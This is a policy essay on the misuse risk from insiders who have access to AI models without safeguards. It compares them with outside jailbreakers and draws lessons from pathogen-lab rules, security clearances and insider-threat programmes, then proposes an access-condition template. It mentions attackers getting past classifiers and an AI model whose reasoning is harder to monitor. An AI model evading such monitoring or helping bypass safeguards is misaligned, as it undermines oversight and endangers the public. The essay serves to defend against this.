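The public far outnumbers any developer's staff, but a member of the public first has to get past the safeguards. She may spend weeks looking for a jailbreak, lose her account, or have her questions sent to a weaker model. An insider with access to an unfiltered version faces none of these obstacles, although her employer knows who she is.

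The two groups can be compared by multiplying the number of public users by the share of would-be attackers who get past the safeguards for long enough to matter. If 100 million people use a public model and 1 attacker in 10,000 gets through, the public poses about as much risk as 10,000 people with unfiltered access. The table shows insiders' share of the combined risk, assuming both groups are equally likely to intend harm and to succeed once they have the model's help. The numbers are again invented.

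| Outside attackers who get past the safeguards | Insiders' share, with 50,000 insiders | Insiders' share, with 500 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 33% |

Outsiders pose most of the risk if the safeguards are weak, so the developer should fix those first. If the safeguards are strong, a large group with unfiltered access poses more risk than outsiders do, and even 500 people can matter. With 50,000 insiders, the two risks are equal when 1 outside attacker in 2,000 gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's contractors used models that still had some refusal training, so their share of the risk would have been somewhat smaller than this comparison implies.

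The share of outsiders who get past the safeguards depends on who is trying. thezvi notes that the UK AI Security Institute has been much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, so a determined expert may do far better than the typical attacker. The share can also rise suddenly if someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone, then fall again when the developer blocks it.

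Insiders account for a larger share of the expected harm if they have a stronger model or are more skilled than the average user, as biology red-teamers surely are. For example, if their model doubles the chance of success, each insider counts as two average users. Good vetting and working logging lower their share.

As a developer improves its public safeguards, insiders account for a growing share of the remaining risk, even if nothing about them changes. If a company spends a year making its classifiers ten times harder to beat, its next step may be to restrict who can use its models without them.

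## What laboratories holding dangerous pathogens do about insiders

Microbiologists had to decide whom to trust with dangerous materials long before AI developers did. Somebody has to grow anthrax bacteria to develop an anthrax vaccine, so a laboratory can't remove the risk by locking everyone out. Until 2001, US rules on the most dangerous pathogens dealt largely with shipping, according to *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. The government began to regulate the people inside the laboratories after an attack that it blames on one of its own scientists.

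### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. By 2007, investigators had traced the spores to a single batch, according to the official summary quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010). Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had made and maintained that batch.

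Ivins killed himself in July 2008, after prosecutors told him he would face charges. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone, but no court tested the evidence.

The evidence that Ivins sent the anthrax letters has gaps. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the FBI's laboratory work in *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (National Research Council, 2011). They concluded that the science alone was not enough to prove that he sent the letters, according to KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011). The Arizona Daily Star reports that nobody has produced clear forensic evidence that he put them in the mailbox. Other people may have been able to reach the spores. PBS's *Secret Reports* describes two security reviews of Fort Detrick, which found dozens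 of former employees still on personnel lists, new hires working with deadly germs before their background checks were complete, and poor control over the stocks.

These doubts would matter a great deal in a trial, but they matter less to someone designing controls, because a laboratory has to fix the problem in either case. If Ivins was guilty, the institute had missed the signs that he was dangerous. If somebody else took spores from his flask, the institute didn't know who could get at its anthrax.

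### The warning signs nobody followed up

A federal judge ordered a review of Ivins's sealed psychiatric records, and a panel of nine psychiatric and forensic experts published its findings in March 2011. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, said that Ivins already had a long history of mental illness when he joined the institute in 1980, which would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if anyone had known. *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (Ryan, 2011) quotes the panel's finding that staff could have got this information from his medical record "had it been pursued".

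The managers who hired Ivins never asked for it, the Arizona Daily Star reports. On his clearance forms, he wrote question marks next to questions about depression and multiple personality disorder, and no one asked what he meant. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of a talk to nuclear security specialists, his therapists sent letters that should have caused alarm, but nobody read them because they were long and hard to decipher. He had also told mental-health professionals that he had committed break-ins. A better psychological test would have added little, since the people responsible for him weren't reading the letters they already had.

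The panel had the advantage of hindsight, since it started with a named suspect and looked back through his life for warning signs. Saathoff had also been an FBI consultant during the investigation. The Hospitalist criticised this kind of double role because it can bias an expert's opinion without the expert noticing. The panel did not offer a way to identify the next attacker. According to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believes that a bioterrorist profile exists. A question mark on a form therefore justifies asking the applicant about it, but is a poor reason to reject them.

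### The select agent rules

"Select agents" are pathogens and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to health or agriculture. A 2002 law extended the rules on shipping them to cover possession and use as well. Under the current rules for human pathogens, *Select Agents and Toxins* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory needs a certificate of registration to hold a select agent. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, and the laboratory needs approval before it changes any of these. The laboratory must also appoint a Responsible Official, who has to be physically present at the site and make sure that everyone follows the rules.

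Each person then needs individual approval. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases in a security risk assessment, and the government decides whether to grant access. The law bars several categories of people outright, including anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. Approval lasts at most three years, compared with five in 2009. By 2009 the FBI was already rechecking people about every six months while their approval was still valid, and it receives an automatic notice if police arrest one of them.

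Under the rules, someone has access if she possesses a select agent or has "the ability to gain possession" of one, so a technician with a key to the freezer counts even if she never opens it. Unapproved cleaners and repair workers need a continuous escort wherever they might reach an agent.

The database search would probably have missed Ivins in 2001, because police databases don't record what patients tell their therapists, and voluntary treatment for mental illness doesn't disqualify anyone. In 2012, the government added another layer of safeguards for Tier 1 agents, those with the greatest potential for mass casualties or economic devastation. They include anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox, which also has some extra rules. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) announced the change, which followed a presidential order.

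| Control | Every select agent | Added for Tier 1 | Added for smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on people | FBI check and government approval | The laboratory assesses each person's suitability beforehand and keeps assessing it | Top Secret clearance for unescorted access |
| Work outside normal hours | No special rule | Only people with specific permission | Staff notify security on entering and leaving |
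| Physical barriers | Locked storage, away from public areas | At least three barriers, plus intrusion alarms | At least four barriers, including a perimeter fence |
| Training | Security training, repeated every year | Yearly briefing on insider threats | Nothing further |

The continuing assessment for Tier 1 is the measure aimed most directly at someone like Ivins. Laboratories must have procedures for staff to report their own problems and those of colleagues, and train them to do so. The barriers and alarms protect much less against insiders, because an approved scientist's keycard opens the doors.

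Finally, the laboratory records what agents it has in long-term storage, where each is kept, who took it out and returned it, and why they used it. It also logs the name, date and time of everyone who enters an area containing select agents. It must audit the relevant stocks when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, and report any theft or loss immediately. Government inspectors can inspect without notice and copy the records.

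As of 18 August 2026, the provisions on registration, personnel, security and records showed no amendments from 2025 or 2026. The security provisions, in section 73.11, date from January 2017.

### Reliability programmes and two-person rules

A personnel reliability programme goes further than the FBI check. It is a permanent system for judging whether people with access to something dangerous are trustworthy, stable and competent. The idea comes from the US nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the Army has a version for biological work. NSABB lists what such programmes may involve: interviews with people who know the applicant, a security clearance, a review of complete medical records, psychological tests, polygraph examinations, credit checks, and drug and alcohol tests. Many of the checks recur after someone is admitted. Participants may face random drug tests and a yearly medical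 examination, and they have to report their own problems and their colleagues'.

A two-person rule forbids anyone from working with the dangerous material alone, so an attacker needs an accomplice or a careless partner. The select agent rules do not require such a rule, even for smallpox. At NSABB's public meeting in April 2009, people from institutions that had tried some form of the rule said it took a lot of resources, and others pointed out that small laboratories don't have enough staff for it.

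The anthrax case shows why requiring a partner is still attractive. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents* include a chart of the hours Ivins spent in the laboratory at night. If he did prepare the spores then, a partner in the room might have noticed. The Tier 1 rule on work outside normal hours is cheaper but weaker, because a scientist with permission can still work alone.

### The dispute over a national programme

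In 2009, with the anthrax case back in the news, NSABB considered whether the government should require a reliability programme at every laboratory with select agents, and decided that this was unnecessary at that time. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reached similar conclusions about screening. It recommended keeping the existing FBI check, with a fairer appeal process, and relying on better monitoring by the laboratories.

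NSABB argued partly that a national programme would harm research. Talented young scientists can choose other fields, and the board feared that many would if studying anthrax required a polygraph test and a search of their medical history. Some research might move to countries with looser rules. Scientists who stayed could become isolated from their colleagues, which might increase the danger from insiders. The country would then have fewer vaccines and treatments when it needed them. Some laboratories with strict programmes told the board that they already found it harder to recruit. However, the board didn't estimate how much research would be lost or how much harm an insider could do, so its conclusion that a national programme might do more damage than an insider is a judgement call. Many of its members were also microbiologists, and the programme would have burdened their own field.

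The other half of the argument was that nobody had shown such programmes work. The National Research Council explained why screening is hard with an example from an earlier study of the polygraph. Suppose that 10 of an agency's 10,000 employees are spies. A fairly accurate test, set to catch eight of them, would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, so only about 1 in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If the agency set the test to fail only about 40 loyal employees, eight of the ten spies would pass.

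Among contractors at an AI developer, the test would probably raise more false alarms for each attacker it caught, because people who want to commit mass murder are presumably much rarer than 1 in 1,000. If the rate were 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure), the first version of the test would reject about 8,000 of 50,000 harmless contractors and catch an average of 0.4 attackers.

Psychological tests also measure the wrong thing. They can detect serious mental illness, but research reviewed by the National Research Council found it no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. Tests of honesty predict theft and other bad behaviour at work, but at the time of the review nobody had linked their results to behaviour that matters for national security.

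The rejection rate of the FBI check is hard to interpret. By 2009 the government had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192, about 0.6%. NSABB took the low rate as a sign that laboratories were screening people well before they applied. The National Research Council pointed out that it could equally mean the check was too lax, and that there was no way to tell without knowing how many dangerous people had applied. The Council is clearly right, and a developer that reports how few contractors failed its vetting has the same problem.

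Both bodies favor relying on attentive managers and colleagues. The evidence for this is thin, though somewhat better than the evidence for tests. According to the National Research Council, case studies of spies and violent attackers show that few act on a sudden impulse and that most give some sign beforehand, which trained colleagues can often spot. But studies of attackers alone can't show how often harmless people give the same signs. NSABB supports engaged leadership largely because the people it consulted often recommended it, yet it demanded much stronger evidence for psychological tests.

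The board also noted that it had received no briefing on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, the most relevant case, and the expert panel would not report its findings on Ivins for another two years. In *Lessons not learned*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Derrin Culp objected to the consensus. He complained that most later writing on pathogen research had ignored the argument that close monitoring of scientists' mental health could have prevented the attack. Culp thinks microbiologists should accept the same scrutiny as scientists who work with nuclear weapons.

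Culp has a point about monitoring, since somebody who had read the therapists' letters could have acted on them. His comparison with nuclear scientists is less convincing, because a full reliability programme consists largely of tests that nobody has shown to work. One case also can't show how many harmless scientists the same scrutiny would have driven out. Even a successful programme's value would be hard to prove, as NSABB admits, because nobody can count the attacks it prevented.

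The Tier 1 rules of 2012 fell between the two positions. As both 2009 reports had suggested, the government sorted the agents by danger so that the heaviest controls would apply to fewer people. It made suitability checks compulsory for Tier 1 but let each laboratory design its own. The rules don't mention polygraphs or psychological tests.

### What AI developers could copy

None of these rules and reports deals with AI, so applying them to unmitigated models is an inference. The easiest part to copy is that approval links a named person to a named agent. A developer could approve one biologist to use one helpful-only snapshot for one uplift trial, and require her to apply again for the next snapshot. Anthropic already exempts some customers' staff from its classifiers by name. If it had applied a similar rule to its feedback platforms, someone would have had to justify 50,000 exemptions.

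The broad definition of access is also worth borrowing, because it would cover administrators who can switch off a classifier but never have.

Tiers of access matter because careful checks are impractical for very large groups. By 2009, the whole select agent programme had processed fewer applications than the number of people who used Anthropic's feedback platforms in eleven months. No developer will give 50,000 short-term workers a suitability assessment and a yearly briefing. A developer could do so for a few hundred people who need a helpful-only model for biology, provided it keeps the filters on for everyone else.

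The select agent rules also cover a change similar to fine-tuning. A laboratory can get a weakened strain of a pathogen exempted, but the exemption ends if anyone restores its virulence. A developer could similarly place a model with its refusals intact in a lower tier. If someone trained the refusals out, the new version and everyone who can use it would move to the top tier.

AI companies could also keep checking people after they start work, though on a different timetable. Three years is a long time at a company that replaces its best model every few months. A contractor may stay for only a few weeks, so their approval could end with the project. The government's more frequent database checks are harder to reproduce because a private employer can't search the FBI's case files. Government clearances, which include continuous checks, could fill that gap for a few people.

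Self-reporting will probably work less well at an AI developer. NSABB wanted a scientist who reports a personal crisis to be moved to other duties without losing her job, because she would otherwise keep quiet. A contractor paid to rate a model's answers usually loses the work when she loses access to the model. A developer that wants contractors to report such crises would have to offer them other tasks at the same pay.

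### Where the comparison breaks down

If a scientist takes a vial, an inventory may show that it is missing. An inventory can't detect a contractor reading a dangerous answer from a model, because reading it removes nothing. This difference is smaller than it seems, because inventories of living things were never very reliable. NSABB points out that someone can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, and that nobody would necessarily miss the sample.

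A developer with complete logs has one advantage over a laboratory, because it can see exactly what each person asked and what the model answered, whereas a freezer record shows only that someone took out a tube and gave a reason. Logs also make a form of two-person rule easier to apply, since the second person can read the transcript later instead of having to be present, as in a laboratory. If logging is off, the developer has no record to review and, unlike a laboratory, no physical stock to count.

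Location is a bigger obstacle, because the select agent rules are written for a building with barriers, entry records and guards. A contractor who works from home can photograph her screen or let someone else use her account. Laboratory staff are forbidden to share keycards or passwords, and a developer can ban sharing too, but it can't check in person who is using a remote worker's account. It could require people to use its most dangerous models only on company premises, which would be reasonable for a small red team but impossible for a large data workforce.

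Both 2009 reports favoured having colleagues report concerns, which depends on people knowing each other well enough to notice a change. A remote worker may also never have spoken to anyone else on her project, so the developer loses the one measure with some evidence behind it and has to rely more on filters and logs.

AI also has no equivalent of the regulator's list. The government decides which pathogens are dangerous, can refuse a person the laboratory wants to hire, and sends inspectors unannounced. An AI developer decides for itself which of its models need restrictions and who may use them. NSABB believed institutions manage their own people best, but it assumed the federal check and the inspections would stay in place.

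The last difference favours the developer, because an insider at a pathogen laboratory can leave with the pathogen, while an insider at an AI company leaves with instructions and still has to obtain it, which may mean getting past the select agent rules. That protection is incomplete, since most select agents also occur in nature, and it disappears if one person has access to both the pathogen and the model. A microbiologist who works with anthrax and also red-teams a helpful-only model has the skill, the material and the model, although she has passed an FBI check, which most contractors have not. A developer that recruits biology experts could ask each of them whether they have access to select agents, and record the answer next to the model version they use.

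## What security clearances and insider-threat programmes can and cannot do

The FBI check on pathogen workers is similar to a security clearance, the US government's main way of deciding whom to trust with secrets, but more limited. Clearances protect information rather than physical materials, so in one respect they are a closer match for controls on unmitigated models, since a cleared analyst can do great harm with something she has only read.

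### How a clearance works

A person can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency, or a company with a government contract, sponsors her because her job requires it. She fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare her answers with police, court and credit records, and for a Top Secret clearance they also interview her and people who know her.

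An official then decides whether to grant the clearance. Since 2017, US agencies have used the same 13 published guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, money problems, alcohol and past handling of protected information. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it, so an old debt that the applicant is paying off need not disqualify her. If doubt remains, the official must resolve it in favour of national security. An applicant who is refused can see the reasons and appeal.

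A clearance alone doesn't entitle its holder to see classified material. The holder also needs a work-related reason, a rule known as need-to-know. Agencies keep their most sensitive material in compartments, each with its own list of approved people, so an analyst cleared for one programme can't browse another. An AI developer that gave every employee who passed a background check access to a helpful-only model would be applying the equivalent of a clearance without need-to-know.

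For decades, the US government repeated background investigations every five years for Top Secret clearances and every ten for Secret. Someone who ran into serious trouble in the second year might keep her access until the fifth. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, introduced continuous automated searches of criminal, financial and other records, which alert officials to changes. This continuous vetting is much faster, but it searches the same kinds of records, such as credit files, which rarely reveal a grievance.

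### The duties that followed Executive Order 13587

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents that her job gave her access to. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587. The order required every agency that uses classified computer networks to set up a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats, and it created a task force to write common standards.

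*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the task force's 2012 definition of an insider threat, which covers any insider whose authorised access leads to harm to US security, whether she causes it "wittingly or unwittingly". The harm can come through espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure or damage to an agency's resources. A cleared employee who used a model at work to plan a terrorist attack would fit this definition even if she had leaked and stolen nothing. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to extend its insider-threat measures to AI models that work on classified networks.

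The British government's personnel-security authority once used "insider" only for someone who betrays trust, but in 2023 it widened the term to include anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation or knowledge of its resources. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the narrower definition. Two companies could therefore correctly report very different numbers of insiders if they use different definitions.

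Under the 2012 standards, agencies must put a senior official in charge, monitor what users do on classified networks, and train staff to recognise and report warning signs. They must also combine information from security, personnel and computing departments so that one team can see all of it. This last requirement is the most useful for an AI developer, because a contractor's repeated questions about toxins might be recorded in one system and a complaint about her behaviour in another, and either might look harmless on its own.

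### Cleared people who did harm

Pistillo and colleagues list six well-known insiders, five of whom had access to classified information. Two of those five and a more recent case show different ways the system can fail.

Ana Montes was a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba until her arrest in 2001. Cuban intelligence had recruited her before she joined the agency in 1985, so later checks could not compare her behaviour with an earlier, loyal period. She also passed a polygraph while spying. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an attacker who applies for a red-teaming job to get the model.

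In 2013, Edward Snowden, a systems administrator employed by a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. Many people regard him as a whistleblower, but the weakness he exposed is the same either way. The permissions that let him maintain the agency's computers also let him reach material he didn't need for his work, so the need-to-know rule did little to restrict him. An engineer at an AI company who can switch off a classifier is in a similar position.

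Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance and posted classified documents on Discord, a chat platform. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had seen him taking notes on classified intelligence and looking at material unrelated to his job. Supervisors told him to stop, but some who knew about his behaviour didn't give security officials the full details, partly because they feared an overreaction. An automated search of credit and police records would have added nothing to what his unit already knew.

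Cases this famous may be unusual, so broader counts are a useful check. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the Defense Department's Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), covers 173 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Among those who began after 1990, most had a clearance that gave them access to classified information (37% did not), two-thirds had volunteered to spy, and 80% received no payment.

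These figures suggest that two common ways of finding spies would often fail. Investigators may find no foreign recruiter in the past of a spy who volunteered, and a search for unexplained wealth will miss a spy who wasn't paid.

The study includes only spies whom the authorities identified, however, and it doesn't measure how many people the clearance process turned away or deterred. It covers fewer than three people a year, in a country where millions held clearances. Vetted people do sometimes betray secrets, but known cases are rare, and none of these numbers measures the share of people who would use a model to build a weapon.

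### The worst practices guide

Nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected failures like these in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They first warn against assuming that serious insider problems are "NIMO" ("not in my organization"). One example is the murder of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, in 1984. Officials had worried about her Sikh bodyguards after she sent the army into Sikhism's holiest shrine, but some stayed in the guard and two of them shot her.

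The same habit would look less dramatic at an AI developer. Managers might read about Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms and conclude that Anthropic had been careless, without asking whether their own vendors' workers also used models without a classifier.

Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that background checks will solve the problem, or that people will read red flags correctly. Their cases include Bruce Ivins, the anthrax scientist, and Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had heard Hasan's extremist remarks, yet his superiors kept giving him favourable reviews. An organisation can know a lot about someone and still have reasons not to act, such as a shortage of staff or a wish to avoid a scene.

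Bunn and Sagan also warn that insiders can learn how the security measures work, that employees may ignore rules that slow them down, and that two insiders may conspire, which defeats a two-person rule. They therefore advise against relying on any single measure. Their cases are all failures, so the guide can't show how often ordinary precautions work and is best used as a list of assumptions to check.

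### The false-alarm sum

Even an excellent check performs poorly when the people it is looking for are extremely rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100,000 people is ill-intentioned, and that a check on 50,000 people catches 80% of those who are and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. As in the earlier estimate for a group of this size, the expected number of ill-intentioned people is 0.5, so the check catches 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of them on average. It also flags about 500 harmless people, which is 1% of roughly 50,000.

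| | Ill-intentioned (expected number) | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.4 | About 500 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | About 49,500 |

Only about 1 in 1,250 people flagged by the hypothetical check is dangerous. Even so, that check is far better than the polygraph in the National Research Council's example, which caught the same share of spies but wrongly flagged about 16% of loyal employees.

A second check of the same quality on the people flagged would reduce the false alarms to about five and still catch 0.32 of the dangerous people on average. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both rely on the same police and credit records, someone whom the first check wrongly flagged will probably fail the second too.

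Whether 500 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they lose their jobs, the company has treated hundreds of people unfairly to remove, on average, less than half an attacker. If they keep working with the classifiers on, the harm is small, but the company might as well leave the classifiers on for nearly everyone.

Vetting alone would also clear an expected 0.1 attackers, and probably more in practice, since attackers can prepare for it. How people use the model is better evidence. Anthropic's search of its feedback platforms was imperfect, but it left only 62 flagged transcripts from ordinary feedback work, and reading those takes much less effort than investigating 500 people.

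### What a private company can check

An AI developer can't run anything as thorough as a clearance investigation. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to get an applicant's written permission before buying a background report, and to show her the report before rejecting her because of it. In California, where several leading developers are headquartered, most employers can't ask about criminal history until they have made a conditional job offer.

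Other laws keep private employers from doing much of the vetting that the government does on its own staff. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from giving applicants polygraph tests. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars medical questions before a job offer and restricts them afterwards, so a company could rarely demand the psychiatric history that might have revealed Ivins's problems. A developer can still confirm an applicant's identity, degrees and past jobs, and talk to references. These checks are more likely to expose an impostor than a qualified biologist who intends harm.

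US law gives employers much more freedom to monitor their own computer systems than to investigate an employee's character, particularly if they tell staff about the monitoring. A developer can generally record every question an employee puts to an internal model. Monitoring how people use a model is also a better approach than investigating their character when attackers are so rare.

With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance, and AI companies employ many people who aren't citizens. A company that required clearances for its most dangerous models would exclude some of its best researchers. It might also break the law, because US employers generally can't turn away permanent residents or refugees for lacking citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export rules, however, can give a company reason to restrict foreign nationals' access, because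 showing them controlled technology can count as exporting it, even inside the country.

Nationality is a poor guide to misuse. Montes, Snowden and Teixeira were all US citizens. The arrest that Compton and Casiano (2026) describe in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* may strengthen calls to restrict foreign staff. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in a room where executives discussed confidential research and product plans. Even if the allegation is true, a case of stealing information is not evidence about who would misuse a model.

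Workers at outside vendors are the hardest group to check. Martin and Mercer observe that the people who do much of technology companies' fine-tuning tend to be poorly paid gig workers "whose ethical values are largely unknown". Snowden was also a contractor, but the government had vetted him to the same standard as its own employees. AI developers have often left this vetting to the vendor. They could instead set one standard for each access class and apply it to employees and contractors alike.

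A common standard would be fairer, but it might not catch many more attackers. Martin and Mercer want AI specialists to learn from personnel security, but they concede that many of its practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

### Help from government

Some developers may eventually need checks that only a government can run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security for protecting the techniques behind a developer's models from theft, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last.

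A formal insider-threat programme first appears at level 3, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could probably reach while still operating like a normal business. Levels 4 and 5 involve vetting to government standards, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company might need government help with some of this. They advise any developer that may need these levels to start planning its personnel checks now, because full implementation could take years.

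Their levels address the theft of know-how, so they apply only partly to misuse. Restricting what a researcher says at conferences helps keep a technique secret but doesn't stop her from questioning a helpful-only model. Compartmentalisation, which the RAND report treats as the main principle of protection, applies much better. A developer doesn't need government permission to keep a biology snapshot away from people who don't work on biology.

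Narrower government help might be enough to guard against misuse. Developers could submit the names of the few hundred people who use helpful-only models for work on dangerous biology, and the FBI could check them much as it checks people who handle pathogens. This would cost far less than full clearances and wouldn't have to exclude foreign nationals. But it would also give the government influence over who works on the safety of private companies' models, and a future administration might use that power against researchers it disliked.

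### Anthropic's plan to watch its development work

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic wants to keep complete, central records of its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The goal was still in place when the company updated the list on 19 October 2026.

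Anthropic's plan resembles the duties that followed Executive Order 13587, because it would let one system search scattered records. It also avoids some of the problems with vetting by looking at what people do. Anthropic's stated concerns, though, are theft, sabotage, tampering with training and adherence to the principles it trains Claude on. The plan clearly covers an engineer who alters a training run, but it may not cover a contractor who asks a model about pathogens, since rating answers on a feedback platform isn't obviously "critical AI development".

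Elsewhere in the roadmap, Anthropic defines its safeguards work as preventing dangerous use of its models through its products "and within Anthropic itself". This is an unusually clear statement that the company is responsible for dealing with insider misuse. But the only safeguards goal with a date is a system for investigating attacks automatically, which will start with cyberattacks on some of its products. Anthropic could extend this system to insider misuse by adding conversations with unmitigated models to the records it plans to search.

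### The dismissals at OpenAI

Monitoring built to catch attackers can also frighten people who want to report that their employer is being careless. Critics of OpenAI saw an example in October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was auditing the incident at OpenAI's request.

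The inquiry reportedly began after a September news article about the design of Astra, an OpenAI model whose reasoning was said to be harder for people to follow. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, the company reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

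OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing 'sensitive' safety data* (2026) cites a BBC report that the information included an outside organisation's analysis of OpenAI's models.

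Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they shared no confidential information with outsiders. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they argue that they acted within their jobs and the norms of the time. They write that OpenAI was developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replies that the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

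The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details about former employees, but without those details outsiders can't check its claim. The researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed, and people use disappearing messages both to hide wrongdoing and out of ordinary caution. Neither side suggests that anyone used a model to cause harm.

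The effect on other employees may be the same whoever is right. The three write that if normal conduct has become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Staff who are unsure of the rules may stop raising problems, including those that make misuse easier. According to Constantin, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. An attacker inside the company could have used that weakness.

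### Keeping reports separate from monitoring

A developer can monitor the use of dangerous models and still protect people who report problems, provided it keeps monitoring separate from reporting. Executive Order 13587 forbids the insider-threat programmes it created from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. A developer could write a similar rule for its monitoring team. It could also route safety reports to someone outside management, such as a board member, and bar the monitoring team from trying to identify who sent them.

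A developer can more easily avoid reading employees' private messages when it looks for misuse than when it looks for leaks. To find someone asking a model for help with a pathogen, it has to search the model's conversations, but it doesn't need to read that person's messages to a friend at another organisation. Leak investigators would start with those messages. California generally bars employers from demanding access to employees' personal accounts and messages, but makes an exception for misconduct investigations, so the law alone won't keep monitoring of model use separate from monitoring of personal messages.

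California's SB 53 also protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It covers only employees who work on safety risks, which leaves out most vendors' workers. It protects reports to authorities or to certain people inside the company, so it usually wouldn't cover a conversation with METR or Redwood Research. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such written rules would help honest staff and make it easier to show that someone had broken them.

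Even with a well-separated reporting channel, an employee may type a dangerous question, discover that a classifier is off, and be flagged by the monitoring system before she reports the problem. The developer needs a rule for such cases in advance, for example that a single test question, promptly reported, counts as a safety report.

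## Writing the access condition and testing that it is true

Background checks, monitoring and reporting rules each cover only some of the people who use unmitigated models. An assessor can't judge the remaining risk unless the developer writes an access condition, which states who has access to which model and which controls apply to them. The condition should be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong.

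### The fields of a complete access condition

The developer fills in ten fields for each access class, so a company with four classes writes four short entries.

| Field | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Class and head count | Who the people are, who employs them, and how many had access over a stated period | The assessor pictures a few dozen staff and misses thousands of contractors |
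| Model version | The exact release or snapshot | The assessor applies one model's test results to another |
| Safeguards on and off | Refusal training, each classifier by subject, account checks | "Reduced safeguards" could mean almost anything |
| Kind of access | Chat, fine-tuning or weights, and the route to the model | A test of one route passes for a test of all of them |
| Duration | How long one person keeps access | A weekend's use looks the same as a year's |
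| Vetting | The standard, and who applies it | The developer and the vendor each assume the other did it |
| Logging and review | What the developer records, who reads it and how soon | Misuse leaves no trace, or nobody looks at the trace |
| Skill and accomplices | The most capable attacker assumed, and who might help her | The developer tests novices although the class includes microbiologists |
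| Exclusions | Which people or harms the assessment leaves out, and why | Readers take silence for coverage |
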